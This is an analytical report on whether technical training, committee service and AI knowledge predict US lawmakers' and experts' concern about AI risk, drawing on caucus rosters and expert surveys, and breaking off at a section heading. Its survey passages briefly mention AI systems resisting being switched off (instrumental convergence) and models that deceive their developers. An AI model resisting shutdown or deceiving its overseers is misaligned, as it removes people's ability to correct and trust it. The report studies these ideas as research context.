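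Within each party, the trained members were more likely to join. Combining the two comparisons raises the overall ratio slightly, to about 3.2, and lowers the probability that chance alone would produce such a result from 6 percent to 4 percent. This is the best evidence that training has some connection with concern, but it has every weakness of the original table. Two of the four trained founders are Foster and Lieu, and there could easily have been one trained Republican founder instead of two.

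Where members come from seems to matter at least as much. Ten of California's 52 House members (19 percent) were among the 29 founders, compared with 5 percent of members from elsewhere. Only three Californians are technically trained. Lieu and Obernolte joined, and Luz Rivas, a Los Angeles Democrat, did not. Among Californians without technical training, 16 percent joined, compared with 10 percent of trained members from other states.

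Comparing Californians only with Californians and everyone else only with everyone else leaves the ratio at about 2.8, so geography doesn't explain away the effect of training. But many other things could matter. Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Sam Liccardo represent parts of Silicon Valley, where AI companies employ their voters and researchers can turn up at a town hall. A member could learn a lot about AI there without taking a computer science class. Whitesides may also have just asked the people he sits with. The roster is consistent with both explanations, and we can't tell from it whether a district makes its member worry about AI or only makes AI hard to ignore.

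### Why trained members are easier to notice

The survey could only include worries that members had expressed in public, and technically trained members have more occasions to express them. This is mostly not a problem with the caucus.

Suppose 20 percent of members worry about AI, with or without technical training, but reporters ask half of the trained members about it and only a tenth of the others. If everyone answers honestly, 10 percent of trained members will be on record as worried, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This fivefold difference would be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from how the cases were collected and not from a real difference in worry between the groups.

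There is good evidence that people seek out members with technical training. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024 that Obernolte, then chairman of the AI Task Force, was one of the people his colleagues went to with questions about AI. Two press profiles also used the same credential to support opposite opinions. TIME's profile of Lieu quotes one of his warnings about AI, then remarks that he would know, given his degree. The Press Herald's profile of Obernolte also says that he "would know", but in support of his calmer view in 2023.

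Members also seek the attention themselves. In a fact sheet, Rep. Ted Lieu's office mentions his degree in the first sentence and calls him a national leader on technology. In January 2023 he introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT from his prompt, that called on Congress to regulate AI. It was the first federal legislation written by AI. The resolution might have looked like a gimmick if a member without technical training had introduced it.

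Party leaders have reasons to encourage this. Inkstick describes an experiment in which Costa and Pereira asked Americans about a proposal to restrict telehealth, meaning medical appointments by phone or video. When the proposal came from an ordinary legislator, 7.5 percent supported it, but 33.8 percent did when the legislator also worked as a doctor. A party that wants voters to accept an unfamiliar AI rule would do well to have a computer scientist announce it. Todd Makse, whose 2022 article won an award from the Center for Effective Lawmaking (*The CEL's 2023 Award for Best Publication on Effective Lawmaking*, 2023), proposed that a professional background also makes colleagues more willing to trust a lawmaker's ideas on related subjects.

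This kind of selection makes trained members more visible whether or not they are alarmed. Someone who had searched in 2023 for members who laughed at the idea of killer robots would have found Obernolte near the top, and might have concluded that people who know the technology find the fear silly. Comparing trained and untrained members on Roe's list is therefore fairer than comparing all members, since everyone on the list had spoken. In that comparison, the two groups were worried at about the same rate.

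The caucus roster avoids much of this bias, because a member could join without ever having given an interview. But the founders probably invited colleagues who already had a reputation on AI, and Foster, Lieu and Obernolte were obvious choices. There is also a bias in the other direction, because one purpose of the caucus is to keep members informed about AI, and members who already understand it need this less.

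Another difficulty is that concern can lead to training. Beyer started a degree in machine learning in his seventies, so he was presumably already interested in the subject. If that interest included some worry, his studies are partly a result of it, and his case can't be evidence that studying AI makes people afraid. Foster's and Lieu's degrees don't have this problem because they long predate modern AI.

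### What research on legislators' backgrounds has found

Political scientists have studied lawmakers' careers before politics, but not yet how those careers relate to lawmakers' views on AI. The existing studies give some idea of how large an effect to expect.

The closest study, *MPs with both an educational and occupational background in STEM* (Myers and Coffé, 2021), examined the bills that all members of the British House of Commons proposed on their own initiative from 2015 to 2017. After adjusting for party, age, experience and several other factors, members with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were no more likely than others to propose at least one bill on those subjects. But members who had both studied and worked in these fields devoted a larger share of their proposals to them, 35 percent compared with 25 percent.

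This difference appeared only among members who cosponsored bills, not among those who introduced them. Myers and Coffé suspect that members without scientific training recruit scientists as cosponsors to make their bills look informed by expertise. The AI caucus could recruit physicists for the same reason.

The British evidence is also a reason not to lump all technical fields together. Women with a science degree had a 72 percent chance of proposing a science bill, while men with one had a 30 percent chance and were less likely to do so than other men. One of Myers and Coffé's explanations is that 38 of the 58 science bills were about the life sciences, mostly health, and more of the women came from those fields. So a person's specific field may matter a great deal even when a scientific background in general doesn't. There may be a similar pattern in the House, where computer scientists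 and physicists joined the caucus and most engineers didn't.

American researchers have studied legislators' occupations more than their degrees, and they mostly find that occupations matter. *The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015) analyzed 64 votes in Congress and state legislatures on tort reform, meaning changes to the rules on suing for damages. Lawyers were less likely than other legislators to vote for limits on lawsuits, even after allowing for ideology. The difference was especially strong among legislators who couldn't run again because of term limits, which suggests that they weren't just pleasing voters. *Business backgrounds and congressional behavior* found that House members from business cast more pro-business votes and received more money from corporate political committees, although the effects were generally modest.

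Other studies find weaker links between lawmakers' earlier work and what they do in office. *Working-Class Legislators, Bill Writing, and Introduction* (2026) reports that members of Congress from working-class jobs vote further to the left on economic questions, but finds only limited evidence that they also write and introduce more legislation for working-class people. Members vote on bills that others have put forward, but writing a bill takes time they could spend on something else. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness* (2025) describes work by Eric Hansen and Sarah Treul that found mixed results on whether relevant experience helps state lawmakers advance their bills.

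Insurance is the most useful comparison for AI, since it is also technical and usually boring to voters. *What Happens When Insurers Make the Insurance Laws?* (Hansen, Carnes and Gray, 2018) examines legislators in 30 states who had worked in the industry. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, former insurance professionals held about 2.5 percent of the seats but sponsored a little more than 6 percent of the insurance bills. If AI works the same way, a few computer scientists would write far more than their share of AI law, and the careers of Lieu and Obernolte fit that pattern well.

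The direction of the effect gives Roe's claim less support. Former insurers knew the business better than their colleagues, and they wrote bills more favorable to it. Legislatures with more former insurers also considered fewer bills to regulate insurance. Hansen and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including campaign money, the hope of a later job, habits of thought learned at work, and loyalty to a profession. None of these requires dishonesty. A former insurer may sincerely believe a rule is foolish because she remembers trying to comply with one like it.

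Foster learned about neural networks at a government laboratory, and Obernolte's company made video games, so neither has habits or friendships from working at an AI company. This may be one reason knowledge could make Foster more alarmed without making him more protective of the industry. The same may not be true of someone who had spent ten years at OpenAI or Google before running for Congress. Such a member would understand the technology better than any current member and might fear it too, but the insurance study suggests their bills would still be easier on the companies.

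## Do committee roles predict concern?

Members without a technical degree can still learn about AI in office. The 24 House members who served on the AI Task Force consulted more than 100 experts in 2024. Two years later, those still in the House were seven times as likely as their colleagues to help found the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. That gap is much bigger than the one for technical training. But several of them already cared about AI when party leaders picked them, so the gap doesn't show that consulting experts made them more concerned.

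### Two accounts of committees

Political scientists have two well-known explanations for why members' committees and opinions are correlated. Keith Krehbiel argued in *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991) that committees exist largely to produce expertise. Legislators can't predict what every bill will do, so a few of them study each subject and the rest rely on their reports. This works best when the specialists want roughly what the whole chamber wants. A farm committee made up of farmers may know a lot about crop subsidies, but other members will discount its advice to increase them.

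The rival account is that committee members already differ from their colleagues before the first hearing. Kenneth Shepsle's *The Giant Jigsaw Puzzle* (1978), a study of how House Democrats got their committee seats, describes members asking for seats that suit them and leaders trying to grant their requests.

If serving on a committee mainly teaches members about its subject, the members of an AI panel should start out with views much like those of their colleagues, change their minds as they hear the evidence, and then influence others in Congress. They would become more worried only if the evidence was worrying. Democrats and Republicans who heard the same briefings should also end up closer together. If members mainly join committees whose subjects already interest them, those on an AI panel should have unusual views from the start, and party should affect their views about as much as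 it affects other members' views.

### The Task Force and the caucus

Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries each appointed 12 members to the Task Force to represent the main committees that handle AI, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024). Eight of the 24 members are among the caucus's 29 founders: Ted Lieu, Yvette Clarke, Bill Foster, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Valerie Foushee, Jay Obernolte and Ben Cline.

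Two of the others could not join. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, retired at the end of 2024, and Michelle Steel, a California Republican, lost her seat in that year's election. That leaves 22. If anyone else on the Task Force has left Congress since, its true joining rate is slightly higher than the table shows.

| | Task Force members who joined | Others who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 6 of 11 (55%) | 15 of 203 (7%) |
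| Republicans | 2 of 11 (18%) | 6 of 207 (3%) |
| Whole House | 8 of 22 (36%) | 21 of 411 (5%) |

The last row includes one independent. In a random draw of 29 House members, one or two would normally come from the Task Force. Eight or more would come from it in about one in 40,000 draws.

This also changes how to interpret the result for technical training. Three of the four technically trained founders (Foster, Lieu and Obernolte) served on the Task Force. Outside it, one of about 19 trained members joined (5 percent), the same rate as for untrained members. Of the 18 Task Force members without technical training, five joined (28 percent). Task Force membership therefore predicts joining even among members without technical training, and training doesn't seem to predict joining outside the Task Force.

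### Learning or self-selection?

The Task Force's leaders were interested in AI long before it met. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* (2024) noted that Obernolte had a graduate degree in AI and that Lieu had led the previous year's stalled efforts to regulate it. Foster had led a House panel on AI in finance, and Beyer was already studying machine learning.

Without those four, 4 of the remaining 18 Task Force members joined, or 22 percent, still far above 5 percent. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But Clarke, Jacobs, Foushee and Cline may also have been interested in AI beforehand, since a party leader who needs someone from a particular committee will naturally choose a member who has shown some interest in the subject.

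Suppose 60 House members were keen on AI in early 2024, and a third of them would have joined any AI caucus. If leaders had drawn all 24 Task Force members from those 60, about eight would have joined the caucus even if they learned nothing on the Task Force. If leaders had instead chosen 24 members who had never thought about AI, and the briefings had persuaded a third of them to join, the number would also have been about eight. So we can't tell from the roster whether members joined because of the briefings or because they were already interested.

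Invitations could also explain some of the gap, because Task Force members already knew one another and one AI post tends to lead to another. When Jeffries created a Democratic commission on AI in December 2025, he promised important roles to the Democrats from the Task Force. Foushee became a co-chair of the commission, and a year later she helped found the caucus.

Separating these explanations would require comparing each member's views before and after February 2024 with those of similar members whom the leaders did not choose, and nobody has done this. The best-documented cases give little support to the idea that the Task Force alarmed people. Foster was serving on it when he called himself an alarmist, but he attributed his alarm to the progress he had seen in AI.

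Obernolte seemed relaxed even after months of chairing the Task Force. When its final report came out in December 2024, he said members didn't all have to agree immediately because "we've got some runway", according to Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024). He proposed emergency powers over dangerous models only in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Eric Burlison, who also served on the Task Force, was the enthusiast at the April 2026 roundtable that AP covered. Eli Crane and Maxwell Frost, who had never served on the Task Force, were among the worried members there.

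The shared briefings also did not narrow the gap between the parties. Task Force Democrats were three times as likely as Task Force Republicans to join the caucus, while among other members, Democrats were about two and a half times as likely as Republicans to join. But only two Task Force Republicans joined, so one more or one fewer would change the comparison a lot.

### What the Task Force left out

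The Task Force may not have alarmed its members partly because it was looking for things they could all support. Its final report named no specific bills because disagreements over wording had made that counterproductive. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, wanted the House to renew the Task Force but was disappointed with its work. The group's *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* called the report incomplete and its conclusions "non-committal and high-level".

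AGI is also missing from the stated objectives of the American Leadership in AI Act, which Obernolte and Lieu introduced in April 2026. The bill combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals and would carry out many of the report's recommendations. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) lists five objectives: better ways to measure and test AI, more research infrastructure, modern rules for the government's own use of AI, education and training, and protection from harms such as deepfakes. None of them mentions superintelligence or loss of control either.

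Parts of the package would still be useful to someone who feared those things. It would support whistleblowers who expose AI risks and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology promote good safety practices. But the testing standards would be voluntary, and a member who expected AI to remain an ordinary office tool could vote for the whole package.

Less than three months later, Lieu introduced his kill switch bill and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. The April package reflects what members from 20 committees and both parties could accept. It clearly doesn't reflect everything Lieu feared, since he had been warning about the destruction of the world for years. A consensus document like the Task Force's report is therefore poor evidence of what any one member believed.

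### Do security panels produce race framing?

Three of the 16 members who attended the House select committee on China's June 2025 hearing on AI (Nathaniel Moran, Ro Khanna and Ritchie Torres) later helped found the safety caucus. That is 19 percent, compared with 6 percent of the rest of the House. Of all the committees, this one seems the most likely to make its members see AI as a race, and it called the hearing "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Chance alone would produce at least three founders about 8 percent of the time, so the difference could be luck, but it isn't a sign that the committee makes its members indifferent to safety.

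The January survey fits this pattern. Of the eight House members it classed as worried about safety, three (Moran, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda) attended that hearing. None of the five it classed as focused on China did. The three may be on the list partly because the hearing gave them an occasion to say something quotable. Even so, it would be surprising to find so many of the worried members on the committee if serving on it taught members to care only about the race with China.

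Khanna became the panel's senior Democrat in January 2026. One advocacy source told Axios that his appointment "could be a big win for Nvidia", the chipmaker (*Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026). By September, he was calling for kill switches and a new federal regulator like those for nuclear energy and airplanes, Hindustan Times reported.

The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee differ. Its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, is one of the five members whom the survey marked as focused on China. Its senior Democrat, Jim Himes of Connecticut, joined the caucus, but he also worries about China. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, he promised the committee would keep investigating how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat on the same committee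 and another founder of the caucus, talks about staying ahead of "our global competitors".

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has presumably seen more secret intelligence about Chinese AI than almost anyone else in Congress, but he has put effort into AI's effect on jobs. He and Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create a commission on AI and the economy, with a first report on changes to jobs due within seven months and recommendations within 13. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* quotes Warner on retraining and displaced workers. It also mentions competition with other countries, but mostly as a reason to prepare the workforce.

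Race framing is just as easy to find on domestic committees. Brett Guthrie, who spoke of a "war for AI", chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the broadest jurisdiction of any committee that writes policy bills. Under him, the committee has held hearings on AI's energy needs and its use in health care, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026). Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, also wants the country to "win the future of AI", but he wants Congress to protect privacy and safety too.

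Obernolte used similar language when he opened a House Science subcommittee hearing in January 2026. He said American leadership in AI was essential to growth and national security, particularly as the Chinese Communist Party sought to undermine it, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. Six months later he was sponsoring one of the strictest AI bills in the House. Talk of a race is so common in Congress that we can infer little from it about a member's committee, or even about how that member would regulate AI.

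Committees do seem to influence which parts of AI their leaders work on. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who will probably chair the Science Committee in January, helped found the caucus, but much of what she plans to do with the committee concerns Trump's cuts to research. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, she names AI, quantum technology and fusion as priorities for legislation, and says that politics may make AI the trickiest of the three. The AI bills her committee has already approved would create a shared research resource and give the government's AI standards body a permanent basis in law. This agenda more likely reflects what her committee controls than a lack of worry about catastrophe.

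### Are chairs more cautious?

Republican chairs have been cautious, but so have most Republicans. None of the chairs of the four House committees discussed here (China, Intelligence, Science, and Energy and Commerce) joined the caucus, which is unsurprising because only about 4 percent of House Republicans did.

Three of the four senior Democrats on the same committees joined (Khanna, Himes and Lofgren, but not Pallone), compared with 10 percent of House Democrats overall. Four people are too few to establish a rule, and these committees all deal with AI, which could explain the higher rate. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that senior members are generally more reluctant.

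A party's senior member on a committee can call for safety laws more easily in the minority than in the majority, because minority members don't have to choose a law, schedule a vote and take the blame if it goes wrong. Once Democrats control the House, it will be clearer whether they are still enthusiastic about such laws.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz has chaired the Commerce Committee for two years. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an AP story from November 2026, reports that he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. The bill he has discussed with Amy Klobuchar would require developers to have government experts verify and test their models, with nuclear and biological threats the main concern. He could have pushed for such a law sooner. He may have delayed because of caution, his party's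 position or a late change of mind.

Members in line for a chairmanship aren't always cautious about what they propose on AI. Bernie Sanders is in line to lead the Senate's health, education and labor committee, but he wants to ban superintelligence. In the first week of December he said that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who will chair the Finance Committee, has sounded more cautious, at least about creating a new AI committee, saying he wants to "see the specifics" first.

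### The Democrats' own commission

The Obernolte-Trahan draft is a good test of whether shared expertise can overcome party divisions. The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it in June 2026, even though Lori Trahan is a Democrat and Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, had run the Task Force with Obernolte.

Jeffries had set up the commission the previous December, complaining that Republicans had "abandoned" the Task Force. Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee are its co-chairs, and Lofgren and Pallone serve because of their committee posts. Its tasks include writing the party's agenda on AI and educating other House Democrats, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its responsibility for the party's agenda gave the commission a reason unrelated to the danger to reject a Republican's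 bill.

State laws probably mattered too, since the draft would have overridden some of them. When the commission began, Pallone said that Congress should learn from the states rather than impose "blanket moratoriums" (Office of Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). Lieu was more open to a single federal standard and had asked tech companies whether they wanted rules from 17 states or from Congress.

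The rejection is weak evidence about concern in either direction, because people can agree that a technology is dangerous and still disagree about who should write the rules. Five months later, all of the five commissioners except Pallone joined the safety caucus alongside Obernolte and Trahan.

Critics suspect that money explains the commission's views better than expertise does. A campaign finance review by the news outlet The Lever found that all five commissioners received outsized support from AI-linked political committees, executives and investors, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. For instance, Leading the Future, a political committee funded by OpenAI's president and other tech investors, endorsed Gottheimer in April 2026, although he had no primary opponent.

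The money didn't stop four of the five from joining the caucus. But joining commits them to very little, and the caucus promises "targeted" rules that many AI companies could accept. Donors also tend to support politicians who already agree with them. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, so she would probably get tech money whatever post she held. A better test would be whether the commissioners vote for a bill that their donors oppose.

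### The fight over a select committee

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders on September 9, 2026, to create a bipartisan select committee on AI in the next Congress. Lieu had privately suggested one for the House. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request two weeks after Gallego. According to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), he argued that AI touches too many subjects for any existing committee to handle, and that task forces and caucuses can't replace a permanent body with its own expertise.

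This is close to Krehbiel's case for having committees. But some existing committees would lose influence, and Solender reported in September that some House members had privately bristled at a possible clash over jurisdiction. Luján tried to reassure senators that the new panel would "complement, not displace" the old ones. Cruz wasn't persuaded, and said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

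His objection doesn't show that he thinks AI is harmless, since he had called it scary two months earlier and chairs rarely fight to keep a subject they consider unimportant. He may also be right, because the Commerce Committee already has staff who know the subject, whereas a new panel would need months to hire people and might lack the power to send a bill to the floor. Senate Democrats have tried something similar before. Chuck Schumer's bipartisan working group brought in tech leaders in 2023, and the next year it recommended $32 billion in spending. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said in November 2026 that people still had the impression that "we haven't done anything".

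The senior Democrat on one House committee supported a select committee to save staff time. The member told Solender that "it would be a waste" to have staff spend their time learning extensively about AI when a select committee could "do that work for me". This is how Krehbiel thought committees should work. Nobody can study everything, and a member who lets specialists study AI has more time for hospitals or taxes. But this member had already dismissed the researcher behind September's warnings, before any specialists had reported. The remark also shows that a senior committee post doesn't guarantee that someone has studied AI.

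Hickenlooper used the contest for Senate majority leader to press for a select committee on AI, withholding his endorsement and writing to both candidates to propose one. Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee covering both chambers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, did too, arguing in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) that the danger of AI systems doing their own research was urgent enough to justify it. Schumer's spokeswoman said he was working with incoming committee chairs on an "ambitious AI agenda", which sounds more like using the Senate's existing committees.

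Schumer, who won the contest on December 1, had promised to focus on affordability and government accountability, according to NEPM's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026). Hickenlooper's letter had three priorities, those two and AI safety. Gallego was still asking for a select committee in late November, but by December 4 lawmakers had not decided whether to create one in the Senate, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In the House, Jeffries was undecided when Solender reported on the idea in September, though most of Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance.

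## Outside Congress, are people who know more about AI more afraid of it?

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the American public is, but they also think a deadly AI accident is more likely. Whether people who know more about AI are more afraid of it therefore depends on what they fear and what they know. Someone can know how to build a model without knowing how fast models are improving or how they can fail. A Senate aide who can't program may have read more about models that deceive their developers than an engineer who trains image classifiers.

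Congress has too few technically trained members to tell these kinds of knowledge apart, but surveys outside Congress have covered thousands of people.

### Experts and the public

In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Only 15 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 percent of the public. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if people who know more about AI were more afraid of it.

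Seventy percent of the experts were very worried about people getting false information from AI, a slightly higher share than among the public, and 56 percent thought the government was more likely to regulate AI too little than too much. The two groups differed much more about job losses, with 25 percent of the experts and 56 percent of the public very worried.

Experts' optimism may also have causes other than knowledge. People who choose a career in AI probably liked the technology to begin with, and many make a living from it. Employers seem to matter too, since 60 percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in the private sector. Pew didn't weight the experts' answers, so the totals also depend on who replied. For example, 63 percent of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country,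 compared with 36 percent of the women.

A newer panel found the same optimism alongside a much darker forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, 57.5 percent of the experts and 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Growing public optimism probably doesn't explain why this gap is smaller than Pew's. In a national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), only 17 percent expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, and 42 percent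 expected it to be bad. LEAP's public group may not be typical, because it consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research.

A few weeks later, LEAP asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause a disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The experts' median answer was 62 percent and the public's was 35 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

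| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years (Pew, 2024) | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years (LEAP, 2026) | 57.5% | 42% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, 2024) | 15% | 51% |
| Median chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 (LEAP, 2026) | 62% | 35% |

These answers don't contradict each other. Someone who thinks AI will save a million lives through better medicine can also expect it to crash a power grid and kill 50 people. The superforecasters were the most optimistic group, but they also gave the highest probability of a disaster, 70 percent. So the experts are more worried than the public about dangers of roughly the size that the FRONTIER Act covers, which are far smaller than extinction.

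### Knowing how to build models

The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is now three years old. In October 2023, it got answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those contacted. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, fifty times Don Beyer's estimate of one in a thousand. The average was higher, at 16 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

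About two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A questionnaire that asked only whether AI would be good or bad overall, as Pew's main question did, would not show this.

These probabilities are rough. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction. This is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than the total, but the median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the total.

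Even a reliable estimate of 5 percent wouldn't show that technical knowledge causes fear. There is little evidence that people who know more about building models are more worried than otherwise similar people who know less. The median estimate was the same among researchers in industry and academia. More than half of the researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

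LEAP offers a better comparison, because its experts include people who study AI without building it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If learning how to train a neural network made people afraid, the computer scientists' beliefs should have differed from the others'. This evidence is indirect, because the early rounds were mainly about AI's progress and effects on society rather than catastrophe.

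A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how well they knew four machine learning concepts, from basic to highly specialized. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Field thinks this is because they focus more on future systems than on the faults of existing ones.

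So people who know how to build models don't seem clearly more concerned about AI, and may be slightly less concerned. This would help explain how Bill Foster and Jay Obernolte could both understand neural networks and disagree for years about the danger.

### Knowing how fast models improve

Experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to progress. LEAP asked its experts to estimate, for two different futures, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In the slow future, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

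| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median estimate was five times as high under rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and about 12 times as high for 2030. Because the same people answered for both futures, personality, politics and employer can't explain the difference. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything so deadly happened.

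This is the best evidence that people's expectations about AI can make them concerned. Those expectations don't have to be correct, so a member of Congress who wrongly believed that AI was about to surpass everyone would also have a reason to worry.

AI experts don't necessarily know how fast AI is improving, either. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. Those surveyed in 2023 said 2047. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts thought it would probably take until 2030 for a model to complete, 80 percent of the time, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. The experts also expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete tasks of about 3 hours and 24 minutes at that success rate. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that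 an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Anyone who thinks the experts underestimate the speed of progress therefore has a reason to think they underestimate the danger too. The median LEAP expert thought AGI, if it came this century, would arrive around 2050. A member of Congress who expects it by 2030 could agree with these experts on everything else and still be much more worried than they are.

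Another panel gave much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) describes a study in which 272 international experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. According to MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent even if progress was rapid, so politicians can cite experts for very different estimates. The two panels may disagree less than it seems, though, because for LEAP a catastrophe had to kill more than 800 million people.

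### Knowing how models can fail

Field also asked about four ideas from AI safety research, and respondents who knew more about these did tend to be more concerned. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. For example, a system with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of winning at chess would both be more likely to succeed if nobody switched them off. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

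Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew scalable oversight well were less likely to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" (15 percent, compared with 41 percent of the others). People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that others overstated the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.23, so this knowledge accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion (the correlation squared).

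Safety researchers might account for much of this pattern. They made up about 9 percent of the sample, they need to know these terms for their work, and they were far more worried than everyone else. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 10 are safety researchers, who all know the terms and are all worried. Of the other 90, 20 know the terms and 70 don't, and 30 percent of each group is worried, so knowing the terms makes no difference among them. Yet in the whole survey, 16 of the 30 people who know the terms are worried (53 percent), compared with 21 of the 70 who don't (30 percent).

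Worry can also lead people to learn about safety. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought a lot about the risks of very advanced AI gave a median extinction risk of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about them. They warned that people may think about these risks because they are already concerned.

Field ran a small experiment that could separate the two. He randomly gave each expert one of four short texts. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. The experts became only slightly more worried after reading, and the changes were too small to rule out chance. This counts against the idea that experts are calm only because nobody has explained the danger to them. But only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, and people may learn very little from a few minutes with an excerpt.

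A talk at Harvard in March 2026 changed the views of people new to the subject more than those of experts. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) compares 89 audience members' answers before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the risk, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the arguments, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

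Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who didn't. This may not contradict Field's result, because almost everyone who goes to a talk with that title on a weekday evening is probably already worried or curious, and a real connection between knowledge and concern could easily disappear in such an audience. The audience also doesn't represent the public, and the speaker trying to persuade them was one of the study's two authors.

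The study is still relevant to Congress because most members are new to these arguments. Jill Tokuda's response to Mark Beall's testimony in June 2025 looks a lot like the newcomers' response at Harvard. Hearing persuasive arguments for an hour can make someone more concerned without teaching them how a model works. Kestin and Soares asked people again immediately after the event, so it is unclear how many were still worried a month later.

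### Not wanting to use AI

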